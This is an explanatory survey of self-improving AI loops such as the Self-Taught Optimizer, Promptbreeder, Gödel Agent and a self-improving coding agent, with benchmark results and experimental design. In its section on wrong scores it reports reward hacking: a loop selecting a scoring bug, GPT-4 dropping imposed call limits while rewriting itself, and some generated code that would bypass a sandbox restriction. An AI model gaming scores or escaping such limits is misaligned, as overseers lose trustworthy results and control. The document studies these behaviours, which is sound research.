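# The empirical record of self-referential improvement loops, from the Self-Taught Optimizer to the Darwin Gödel Machine

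## What a self-referential improvement loop is and how to test one

A self-referential improvement loop is a computer system in which a program that makes improvements also improves itself. The program writes a new version of itself, and the new version does the next round of work. The idea dates from the 1960s. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built the first such loop to run on a language model in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, where OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote a short program whose job was to improve other programs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own source code for 80 rounds, and its score on a standard set of software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. The agent may have become better at improving itself, or any competent programmer, human or artificial, might have achieved the same rise by revising a crude first version 80 times. Distinguishing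 these explanations requires some vocabulary and one particular experiment.

### Models and scaffolds

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training it on a large body of text. The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use frozen models, whose weights stay the same throughout an experiment. They instead rewrite the scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the model, with its prompts, tools, workflow and memory. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this code the harness in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They count a model as an agent only when it runs in a loop that lets it observe, act and observe again.

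Rewriting the scaffold can improve results without changing the model inside it, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and a scaffold can exploit that. Suppose a model fixes a certain bug in 30% of attempts. A scaffold that collects five answers, runs a reliable test on each and keeps one that passes will fail only if all five are wrong. If the attempts are independent, that happens with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the success rate rises from 30% to about 83% with the same weights. Other changes give the model information it lacked, such as the right file to read or the error message from its last attempt. None of this helps much with a bug that the model would never fix on any attempt.

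The choice of scaffold has a large effect in practice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software problems with an early scaffold, which looked up relevant text and added it to the prompt, and 28.3% of the same set with a later one called CodeR. With differences this large, a program that searches for better scaffolds has plenty of room to improve performance.

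Freezing the model also helps isolate the loop's contribution, since newer models raise scores quickly on their own. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. An experimenter who swapped in a newer model halfway through a run could not tell how much of the gain came from the loop. Freezing the model does narrow the result, though. Zelikman and colleagues write that their system is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes.

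### From proof to measurement

Recursive self-improvement, in the full sense, is a process in which a system repeatedly raises its own ability to improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in 1966. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument gives little indication of how fast machines would improve. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements can continue forever without adding up to more than twice the first. Improvements could shrink in this way if systems become harder to improve as they become more complex.

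Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, turned the idea into a precise design. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who built mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the outside world and may be quite mediocre. The other searches for proofs. The machine also holds a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and its goal. In the standard case the goal is expected future reward:

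u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's present state, Env the state of its environment, r the reward at each time step, t the present moment and T the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the code and, for each, tries to prove that u is higher if the machine switches to the rewrite now than if it keeps its present code. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine switches. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

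The theorem compares switching to a rewrite with keeping the present code, which includes continuing to search and adopting any better rewrite found later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for something better. Schmidhuber concludes that such a rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the goal. Because u counts all future reward, the proof must also account for every later self-change that the present one helps make possible.

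Some improvements are easy to prove worthwhile. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes negligible time to install, a proof of its benefit doesn't require calculating u exactly. Other improvements cannot be proved worthwhile even in principle. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. If the statement that an improvement is worthwhile is one of these, a Gödel machine must pass over that improvement. A machine with limited time and memory must also pass over improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

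For a language-model agent, proving that a change helps is difficult well before Gödel's theorem becomes relevant. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a tool, such as a code search or a program that runs tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the developers trained the model and on the task, and a testing tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another. To prove the benefit, someone would need axioms describing how billions of weights respond to the tool across all the tasks the agent will meet, and nobody has such axioms. A stronger theorem prover would not supply them, because the main obstacle is our limited ability to describe the model and its future tasks, and our limited ability to make deductions from that description is secondary. Schmidhuber responds to worries about an uncertain world by pointing out that the axioms can include probability theory. That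 is true, but somebody still has to specify the probabilities.

The alternative is to try the change and see whether it helps. Schmidhuber had done this in the 1990s with his success-story algorithm, which periodically undid a learning program's changes to itself if they had not been followed by faster gains in reward. He considered the Gödel machine more powerful in theory. The Darwin Gödel Machine returns to testing changes by trial, running each rewritten agent on a set of programming tasks and recording the score.

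A benchmark score establishes much less than a proof in Schmidhuber's sense, which covers the machine's whole future, including its future self-changes. The score measures how well the new agent does some tasks on one occasion, and does not directly measure how well it will rewrite itself. Chen and colleagues would class a loop that relies on such scores as bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed, external standard. They distinguish this from an open-ended process that also rewrites its own criteria or machinery of improvement. By their count, nearly all of the literature is about bounded self-refinement.

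### Three claims and one control

Reports of self-improving systems tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the agent's task score rose, that the improver became better at improving, and that the gains compounded.

A higher task score is the easiest improvement to establish. The test compares the first and last agents, running on the same frozen model, on held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in choosing or guiding the changes. The tasks must be held out because these loops produce many agents and select the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to luck. If 40 agents of identical ability each have a 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, the top scorer will typically solve about 22, or 44%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which narrows the spread of scores, but the top score is still biased upward. Testing the selected agent on new tasks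 removes this bias.

The direct way to test whether an improver has become better at improving is to give the original improver and the latest one the same agent and the same budget, then compare the agents they produce over many trials. Researchers often rely on an inference instead. Zhang and colleagues reason that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that scores higher on coding tasks should be better at rewriting itself, and they call this a key assumption of their work. The assumption is plausible up to a point, but some gains on coding tasks may not carry over. For example, a scaffold that makes five attempts at fixing a bug and keeps one that passes a test works because the test is quick and reliable. The nearest equivalent for improving an agent is a whole benchmark run, so the same method may be much less useful there. Deciding what to change in an agent is also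 a different skill from fixing a fault that somebody else has already described. Zelikman and colleagues warn that a program that is better at improving solutions to ordinary tasks need not be better at improving itself.

Compounding, in which earlier improvements make later ones larger, faster or less resource-intensive, is the strongest claim and the one that matters for Good's argument. The evidence for it has to cover several generations, each produced by the one before, and show that the ability to improve is still increasing. A steadily rising score is not enough, since an improver that never changed could add two points a round for quite some time. A single better improver is not enough either, since its gain might be followed by a plateau.

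The fixed-improver control best distinguishes these claims. Researchers run the loop a second time, and the only difference is that the original improver makes every change, however good the later agents become. In an example with invented numbers, agent A scores 20 on a test.

| Round | Full loop | Score | Fixed-improver control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 20 | A | 20 |
| 1 | A rewrites A, giving B | 26 | A rewrites A, giving B | 26 |
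| 2 | B rewrites B, giving C | 34 | A rewrites B, giving C* | 31 |
| 3 | C rewrites C, giving D | 41 | A rewrites C*, giving D* | 35 |

The full loop gained 21 points. The control, which had no self-reference, gained 15 because A kept working on an agent with room for improvement. Self-reference therefore added an estimated six points. The two runs do the same thing in the first round, so self-reference can make a difference only from the second round onward, and a short experiment leaves few rounds in which its effect could appear.

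The example also shows why compounding is hard to detect from a curve of scores. Between the second and third rounds, the gain fell from eight points to seven in the full loop and from five to four in the control, perhaps because the easy fixes were running out. The full loop's smaller gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it was getting worse at improving agents. Comparing the two third-round gains is also imperfect, because by then the runs were working on different agents. A cleaner test would give A, B and C the same agent to rewrite and check whether the gain rises from A to B and again from B to C.

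For the control to be useful, the two runs need the same model, the same number of rounds, the same rule for choosing which agent to modify next, and roughly the same spending. Spending matters because a rewritten improver that makes ten times as many calls to the model may do better because of the extra calls. Both runs also need to be repeated, because if identical runs differ by five or six points, a six-point gap between one loop and one control could be due to chance. Repetition takes a long time, though, since a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on its main benchmark took about two weeks.

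### What the two coding benchmarks ask of an agent

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of programming tasks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue, a report filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, which the project's programmers later resolved. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. It gets credit only if the edited code passes every test in a hidden set. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check whether the problem has been fixed, while the rest already pass and check whether the edit broke anything else.

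One of the tasks concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. According to the bug report, a function called kernS crashes when given the text "(2\*x)/(x-1)", because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value, and fix the code. The hidden test calls the function on the same text and checks that it returns the right expression.

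To assemble SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers per problem, and discarded those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Many flawed problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that a strong model often failed. About 59% had serious flaws, such as a test that required a function name missing from the description. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, enough to limit a model that hasn't memorized the solutions to a score of roughly 84%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

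Memorized benchmark solutions are less of a problem for testing improvement loops than for ranking models. Changing the scaffold around a frozen model doesn't change what the model has memorized, so memorization alone cannot easily explain a rise from 20% to 50%. A new scaffold might still be better at eliciting memorized solutions, so a gain that carries over to other tasks is stronger evidence of improvement than the same gain on SWE-bench Verified alone.

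Polyglot is a smaller and tidier test than SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it as 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a website for learning to program, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The agent gets written instructions and a file to complete, must keep the existing function names, and may use only the language's standard libraries. In "state-of-tic-tac-toe", a Java exercise listed in Harbor's *aider-polyglot*, the program reads a board and determines whether the game is won, drawn, still going or impossible under the rules. A Polyglot task mostly means writing one file from scratch, while a SWE-bench task can mean tracing a fault through several files of a large project.

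The public Polyglot leaderboard allows two attempts and shows the test results if the first one fails. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and never showed their agents the results, so the agents' scores are lower than leaderboard scores for comparable systems, and the two sets of scores should not be ranked together.

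## The Self-Taught Optimizer: a program that improves the program that improves programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer worked on much smaller problems than those in SWE-bench or Polyglot. Zelikman and colleagues gave it short algorithm-design puzzles because the loop has to score many answers, and a computer can score each one in seconds. The program that the loop rewrites, called the improver, began as 22 lines of Python.

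### The improver and its score

A task in this system consists of a starting program s and a utility function u, which runs a program and returns a number for how well it did. An improver I takes both, together with a language model L, and returns a new program:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

If the improver works, u(s′) is higher than u(s). Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first improver by hand and call it the seed improver. It puts the starting program and the source code of the utility function into a prompt and asks the model for an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial". It requests a batch of answers, extracts the code from each, runs the utility function on every candidate and returns the one that scores highest. It doesn't use the results to make a second request. It also doesn't compare the winner with the starting program, so if every candidate is worse than the original, it still returns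 one of them.

Since an improver is itself a program, it can also be the starting program, provided there is a utility function for improvers. The one in this system is the meta-utility, written û, which is the average score of the programs that an improver produces over a set D of ordinary, or "downstream", tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

The loop then takes one line:

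Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The improver from the previous round receives its own source code as the program to improve and the meta-utility as the score to raise, and whatever it returns becomes the next improver.

Here is an example of the first round, with invented scores. The seed improver I₀ puts its own 22 lines and a description of û into the prompt, and GPT-4 returns five rewritten improvers. To choose among them, I₀ runs û on each. Suppose the third rewrite requests three batches of answers instead of the seed's one. û gives this rewrite a weak program for an ordinary task, the rewrite obtains new programs from GPT-4 and returns the best of them, and that program scores 61%. Because GPT-4's answers vary, û repeats this four more times and gets 58%, 71%, 66% and 74%, for an overall average of 66%. If the other rewrites average 62%, 60%, 50% and 0% (the last one crashes), I₀ returns the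 third, which becomes I₁. The change begins to affect how the loop searches for improvers in the second round, when I₁ works on its own code and requests three batches of rewritten improvers.

When GPT-4 rewrites an improver, its prompt describes û only as an average over some tasks and does not include the tasks, so GPT-4 cannot write a trick for one puzzle into the improver. Selection can still favour improvers that happen to suit the puzzle, because û scores them on it.

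The meta-utility measures how well a program improves ordinary programs, but the loop also depends on how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues sketch a score that would cover both, using a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, the program is scored on ordinary tasks. On tails, it writes its own successor, and the coin is tossed again for the successor. With λ at one quarter, the process uses an improving program four times on average, including the final use on an ordinary task, so a program scores well only if its successors do too. This score takes more computation to evaluate, and the experiments use the plain meta-utility.

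### Learning parity with noise

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each instance has a hidden subset of the positions in a ten-bit string. A program receives 100 training strings, each labeled by whether the hidden positions contain an odd or an even number of ones, and must predict the labels of 20 new strings. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, the string 0100100010 has a one in all three, so its label is "odd". The noise comes from incorrect training labels, about 5% of them in the published scoring code. Random guessing scores 50%.

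Computer scientists conjecture that large versions of this puzzle are intractable, but ten bits allow only 1,024 subsets. A program can try them all within the two-second limit and keep the one that agrees with the most training labels, which would almost always be the right one. The puzzle therefore left a lot of room for improvement, but GPT-4 often failed to use it, partly because some of its more elaborate programs ran out of time. One approach trained a neural network for a thousand rounds.

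During the loop, the utility function averaged a program's accuracy over 20 instances, and the meta-utility averaged over five repetitions of the same task. For the final scores, Zelikman and colleagues used 50 instances not used in the loop. With GPT-4, the seed improver's programs averaged 61% on these instances. Across five independent runs, mean accuracy rose during the first one to three rounds, though individual runs did not always rise. The later values are plotted with error bars but not tabulated, so the direction of the change is clearer than its exact size.

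Chain of thought, a simpler method in which the model reasons step by step before answering, scored 57.7%. Greedy iteration, another simpler method, keeps the best program so far and tries to improve it again. It scored 64.2%, about three points more than the seed improver. Greedy iteration is an ordinary hand-written loop that doesn't rewrite any improver, so self-reference isn't needed to explain about three points of the self-referential loop's gain.

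Neither method is a fixed-improver control, which for this system would be:

Iₜ = I₀(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Self-reference can matter only from the second round, so in a rise over one to three rounds, it could have contributed in at most two. Five runs are also few for detecting such an effect.

Zelikman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far scores from a limited set of tasks can mislead. If the n tasks are random draws from some wider range of tasks, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every improver of up to l characters has a meta-utility within ε of its true average over that range, where

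ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and |Σ| is the number of different characters available. At realistic sizes the guarantee is too weak to use. For improvers of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 100, bringing ε down to 0.1 takes about 460,000 tasks, and the experiment had five copies of one. The evidence that the gain is real comes from the held-out instances.

### Carrying the improver over to other tasks

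A stronger result came from testing one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds on the parity puzzle, on five tasks not used in its development. It and the seed improver received the same starting programs.

| Task | Starting program | Seed improver's result | Improved improver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
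| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (raw score) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

In 3SAT, a program has to find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 conditions at once, within a hundredth of a second. In Maxcut, it has to divide a network into two parts so that the connections cut have the greatest total weight. In the quadratic assignment task, it has to place facilities at locations, balancing the flow between them against their preferences. The gain on quadratic assignment was small, perhaps because the starting program, written by GPT-4, was already a reasonable search method, whereas the starting program for parity without noise guessed at random.

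This comes close to the direct test of an improver. The new version was better on all five tasks, which is good evidence that the loop had produced a better improver of small programs. However, the comparison covers only one improver and does not ensure that both versions use equal resources, as a fair test would.

Zelikman and colleagues print the code of the improver they used. It requests a batch of answers at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's output is) and returns the best program from all three batches. The seed improver requests one batch of the same size at one temperature, so the new improver has three times as many candidates to choose from. The new improver also stores scores to avoid computing them twice. Another line recalculates the temperatures from the scores, but it has no effect because a Python loop keeps going through its original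 list even if the program assigns a new list to the same name.

A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the improvement on both 3SAT and parity without noise could come from sampling more candidates. If each batch on 3SAT either succeeds fully or fails, the seed's score of 21.2% means that 21.2% of batches contain a fully successful program. Three independent batches would then all fail with probability 0.788³, or about 49%, giving an expected score of 51%. The same reasoning raises the score on parity without noise from 59.3% to about 73%. These figures are crude because real programs can succeed partially. The rest of the improvement might come from the variety of temperatures, or from chance.

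The improver that Zelikman and colleagues show after ten rounds also, in effect, samples repeatedly from one prompt at different temperatures and keeps the best answer. It looks much more sophisticated because it keeps a list of the three best programs, switches at random between lower and higher temperatures, adjusts the balance according to which has worked better, and stops after three unsuccessful attempts in a row. But it composes its prompt once, before the search begins, so every request to GPT-4 contains the original program and none contains the better programs on the list.

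More sampling is a real improvement, and the loop found it without help. But any engineer could make the same change by editing one number in the seed improver, so it is weak evidence for the value of self-reference. Later work raises the same doubt about automatic scaffold design in general. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent architecture, cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that automatically evolved scaffolds do not consistently beat spending more computation on each problem when feedback and computing budgets are equal.

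The meta-utility has held up better. In *FreeEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a file of instructions that guides a coding agent as it improves other agents. They scored each version of the file only by the agents it helped produce, then tested the finished versions on fresh agents and held-out tasks. Across four benchmarks, the hand-written instructions raised a fresh agent's score by at most 1.1 points, while the learned ones raised it by 2.2 to 13.8. They ran each search only once, so it is hard to say how much the results would vary. They also kept the instructions that control the outer search fixed and separate from the copy under revision. An improver can thus get better under a controller that never changes, which is some reason to credit the meta-utility for such gains before crediting self-reference.

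### The strategies GPT-4 wrote

Across many runs, GPT-4 proposed many search methods for improvers. The most common was beam search, in which the improver keeps the best few programs and asks the model to improve each one. Some versions followed this procedure, including one that generated ten programs at a high temperature, kept the best three, and sent each back to the model for refinement at a lower temperature.

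GPT-4 also often proposed genetic algorithms, which treat programs as a population, combine pairs of them, make small random changes and keep the fittest. Many of its versions changed random characters or joined the first half of one program to the second half of another, which almost always breaks the code. The sensible versions had the language model combine and change the programs. Other proposals improved a program one function at a time or used simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck and becomes stricter later. The loop did not adopt every strategy GPT-4 proposed.

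The version of GPT-4 in these experiments was trained on data up to September 2021, before researchers published Tree of Thoughts, a well-known scaffold that resembles beam search, so it probably did not copy that scaffold. But the underlying search methods are much older and appear in textbooks. Zelikman and colleagues accept this and say the novelty is in automatically applying known methods to a language model's own scaffold. They also observed that changes in later rounds tended to be smaller and less inventive, such as storing scores or adding a new temperature schedule. Among the exceptions was the improver described above, which began switching between cautious and adventurous requests only in its seventh round.

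### Weaker models

With GPT-3.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, the loop usually failed. Zelikman and colleagues ran it 25 times on the parity puzzle. Only three runs (12%) improved by at least 3%, and the mean score fell.

With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% on the puzzle and GPT-4 scored 61%, mainly because fewer of GPT-3.5's programs were so complicated that they ran out of time. Yet GPT-3.5 was worse at rewriting improvers. This is a single comparison on one puzzle, but it counts against assuming that a system's task score reliably predicts its ability to improve itself.

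Some of the improvers GPT-3.5 wrote replaced bits of text at random, with a small probability for each line. This is more likely to damage a long improver than a short puzzle solution. If each line has a 2% chance of damage, a five-line program stays intact about 90% of the time, and a 40-line program only about 45% of the time. An improver can therefore do tolerably on the puzzles that determine its meta-utility and then break its own code in the next round.

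The other failure arose because most candidate improvers were harmful. An improver that accidentally returns its input unchanged does no damage, so it can get the highest meta-utility in a bad batch. Once it becomes the current improver, every later round applies it to its own code and gets the same code back, so improvement stops for good.

Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, did poorly on the puzzle but declined more gradually than GPT-3.5. Most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation or a reworded prompt. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, concludes from these results that a recursive structure is not enough and that the model must also be able to improve the mechanism. The experiments support this for the three models tested, but they do not show how much capability is enough or whether more would make the gains compound. Zelikman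 and colleagues suggest that a larger budget and a stronger starting scaffold might partly compensate for a weaker model.

### When the score is wrong

An early version of the parity experiment produced an "accuracy" of more than 1000%. The scoring code counted the predictions that matched the correct labels and divided by the number of test strings. It was written for predictions in a simple list, but one rewritten program returned them in an array of a different shape.

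NumPy, the Python library that did the counting, does not always report an error when two arrays have different shapes. If a program returns 20 predictions as a column, NumPy compares each of them with all 20 correct labels, making 400 comparisons. Even random guesses match about half the time, giving around 200 matches. Dividing that by 20 predictions gives an accuracy of around 1000%. The published scoring code prevents this by flattening both arrays before comparing them.

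Researchers use the term reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that its designers did not intend. The program does not have to intend this. A loop that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will keep a candidate that triggers a scoring error as soon as one appears, and here the false score was far above any that a valid solution could reach. In a self-referential loop the effect can also spread, because an improver selected through an error then writes the next improver.

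In runs that did not strictly enforce limits on calls to the model, most programs kept to the limits at first. Programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop selected them. When the limits were part of the seed improver's prompt, GPT-4 often dropped them while rewriting the improver, citing simplification. Zelikman and colleagues then moved the limits into the description of the utility function, which the improver does not rewrite. In a separate test, under 1% of the improvers that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote contained code that would have bypassed a safety restriction on running programs.

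### Limits of the system

Zelikman and colleagues regard the unchanged language model as the system's fundamental limitation, since every rewrite depends on the ability of the same GPT-4.

The loop also keeps only one improver at a time, so a harmful rewrite can replace a better parent and become the starting point for the next round. A Gödel machine would need a proof before replacing its code. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that keeping a population of improvers might help, and the Darwin Gödel Machine later kept a population in its archive.

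Costs rise steeply because the system must run each candidate improver to score it. One published version of the meta-utility permits 25 evaluations per round. Each evaluation runs an improver five times, and each run can call the model five times for up to five answers per call. These limits allow up to 3,125 answers per round, in line with the roughly 3,000 GPT-4 calls that Zelikman and colleagues report for each round of each run. They justify the expense as a one-time investment in an improver that can then work on many tasks. The method still depends on a utility function that is inexpensive to evaluate, and they avoided benchmarks such as SWE-bench partly because scoring every candidate on a whole set of realistic problems would have cost too much.

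The Self-Taught Optimizer paper does not claim that the loop outperformed human engineers. It says the researchers did not believe, at the time of publication, that the loop's scaffolds were better than those experts had built by hand.

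## Promptbreeder, Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent

In the Self-Taught Optimizer, the improver wrote programs that solved puzzles but did not solve puzzles itself. Three systems from 2023 to 2025 brought solving and improving closer together. Promptbreeder evolved instructions for answering questions, along with the instructions used to rewrite them. Gödel Agent kept its problem solver and its improver in one running program that could rewrite itself. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the same agent fixed bugs in other people's software and edited its own code.

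### Prompts that rewrite prompts

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, left the program code alone and evolved only text. A task-prompt accompanies a question and tells the model how to approach it, as in "Let's think step by step". A mutation-prompt tells the model how to rewrite a task-prompt, as in "Make a variant of the prompt". If P is a task-prompt and M a mutation-prompt, the model produces new versions of them by

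P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

where + joins two pieces of text. H is a "hyper-mutation" prompt, which asks the model to summarize and improve an instruction. Fernando and colleagues wrote H by hand, and it never changes. The language model (Google's PaLM 2-L), the scoring method, the order in which the system applies its prompts and the menu of nine mutation methods also stay fixed.

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units, each usually containing two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. It draws two units at random, scores both on training questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. The copy enters the population untested, but a poor copy will probably lose its next contest. A typical run lasts 20 to 30 generations. Unlike the Self-Taught Optimizer, Promptbreeder has no meta-utility, so nothing scores a mutation-prompt directly. A mutation-prompt survives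 if the task-prompts in its unit do well, even if it contributed little to their performance.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Promptbreeder's best evolved prompt scored 83.9% on test questions with the model PaLM 2-L. The best hand-designed prompt scored 60.5% with the same model, and one from OPRO, which rewrites prompts using a single fixed mutation-prompt, scored 80.2%. Promptbreeder's lead was larger on the algebra questions of AQuA-RAT, where it scored 62.2% and the next-best method with PaLM 2-L scored 45.7%. The winning GSM8K prompt was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. It contains no advice about arithmetic, so the search probably found a phrase that happened to suit PaLM 2-L.

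OPRO has a fixed improver, but it differs from Promptbreeder in too many other ways to serve as a control. Fernando and colleagues came closer with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. In one, the system made ordinary changes to task-prompts instead of rewriting its mutation-prompts. Removing any of the self-referential parts hurt performance in nearly all cases. The initial rewording of the task-prompts mattered most, but it happens only once and so cannot compound. The runs were small, with 10 units and 200 evaluations each.

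Another ablation, on hate speech detection, roughly measures the effect. The full system scored 81.6% from a deliberately vague starting instruction. Without varied starting prompts or any rewriting of mutation-prompts, it scored 68.7%. Restoring the rewriting raised the score to 70.4%, and also restoring the varied starting mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. The rewriting, which is the strictly self-referential part, thus added less than two points here, and variety in the starting prompts added more.

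The success rates of the different mutation methods on GSM8K give self-reference mixed support. Rewriting a mutation-prompt and then applying it produced a better task-prompt 23% of the time, against 12% for an ordinary mutation. But the most successful method, at 42%, wrote a new mutation-prompt from scratch, using the problem description and a randomly chosen "thinking style". That method ignores earlier mutation-prompts, so it cannot build on them. The most successful individual mutation-prompt was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which is H almost word for word, so the run produced no better instruction for rewriting prompts than the one Fernando and colleagues had already written.

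### Rewriting a running program

By 2024 researchers were also using language models to write the code of whole agents. In Meta Agent Search, which Hu, Lu and Clune published that year, a "meta-agent" programs other agents and sees how they score, but its own code never changes. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, express the difference in two equations. Let π be the policy, meaning the code that solves the task, r its score, and I the procedure that improves it. A system like Meta Agent Search computes

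πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

and Gödel Agent computes

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

where g is a goal stated in words. The improvement procedure now appears among its own inputs and outputs.

Yin and colleagues did this with monkey patching, which replaces parts of a Python program while it runs. The agent can read its own code from memory, test its current policy on a validation set, write new code into memory, and call its improvement function again. The next call uses whatever code is then in place, so a change takes effect before any test has shown that it helps. The agent then uses the new score to decide whether to keep going, try something else or restore an earlier version. It cannot change the models' weights or the scoring function.

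OpenAI's GPT-4o did the rewriting, and the older GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The agent began with a plain chain-of-thought policy and ran six times on each benchmark, with up to 30 rounds per run. The scores below come from separate test questions on reading comprehension (DROP), maths in several languages (MGSM), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
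|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Gödel Agent | 80.9 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 34.9 |
| Gödel Agent, no restrictions | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 55.7 |

The lead over Meta Agent Search is clear only on MGSM; on the other three benchmarks, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Yin and colleagues found that the large gain in the bottom row came mainly from the agent calling stronger models such as GPT-4o to answer the questions. That is a sensible strategy for an agent, but it makes the result weak evidence of how much a better scaffold can improve a frozen model.

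The winning policy on MGSM asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, tells it to verify each step and give an integer, and returns the most common answer. A hand-written method that also returns the most common of several answers scored only 28.2%, so voting can't account for much of the rise. The wording of the prompt or the required answer format may have mattered more. The rise is unlikely to be luck, because 30 independent samples from the starting prompt all scored around 30%.

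Comparing Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search doesn't isolate the effect of self-reference. Meta Agent Search has a fixed improver, but it is a different system, and its scores come from the earlier paper. Some of Gödel Agent's success also depended on tools that Yin and colleagues supplied by hand. When they removed the error handler, which lets the agent carry on after its new code crashes, the MGSM score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%, a bigger drop than Gödel Agent's lead over Meta Agent Search.

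The agent rewrote its improver as well as its solver. In runs on the Game of 24, a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, it added more detailed error analysis and a way to optimize in parallel. Yin and colleagues do not measure whether these additions made later changes better. The largest gain on that puzzle came after six failed attempts, when the agent stopped asking a language model for answers and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle.

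Editing a live program is also risky. In 100 runs on MGSM, performance dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with a worse policy than they started with. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code and could no longer repair it. But a full set of 30 rounds on the four benchmarks cost only about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

### One agent for both jobs

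In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) point out that Gödel Agent changes small parts of itself through special-purpose tools and is not a general coding agent. Their own system, SICA, uses the same tools to fix bugs and to edit its own Python codebase. They hoped that as SICA got better at programming, it would also get better at editing itself, and that these gains would compound.

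The starting agent could already open and overwrite files, run commands, and hand work to three sub-agents for coding, general problem solving and reasoning. A separate language-model process, the "overseer", checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or off task, and could cancel its work. The agent could edit all of this code, but the models and the rule for choosing which agent makes the next edit stayed fixed. Most roles used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning sub-agent used OpenAI's o3-mini.

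Each round begins with a benchmark run, and the results go into an archive with the agent's code. The agent with the highest utility so far then studies the archive, picks one improvement and implements it in its own codebase, which gives the next agent. If the new agent turns out worse, it stays in the archive as a record, and the earlier one edits again. The utility of an agent on a problem is

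U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds. An agent that runs out of time gets half of U.

An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 gets a utility of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15, or 0.85. One that solves it but uses nearly all the allowed time and money gets about 0.5. An agent that gives up at once also gets about 0.5, so on very hard problems the formula can reward quitting. SICA's agents evidently kept trying, but the loop heavily favoured speed and low cost.

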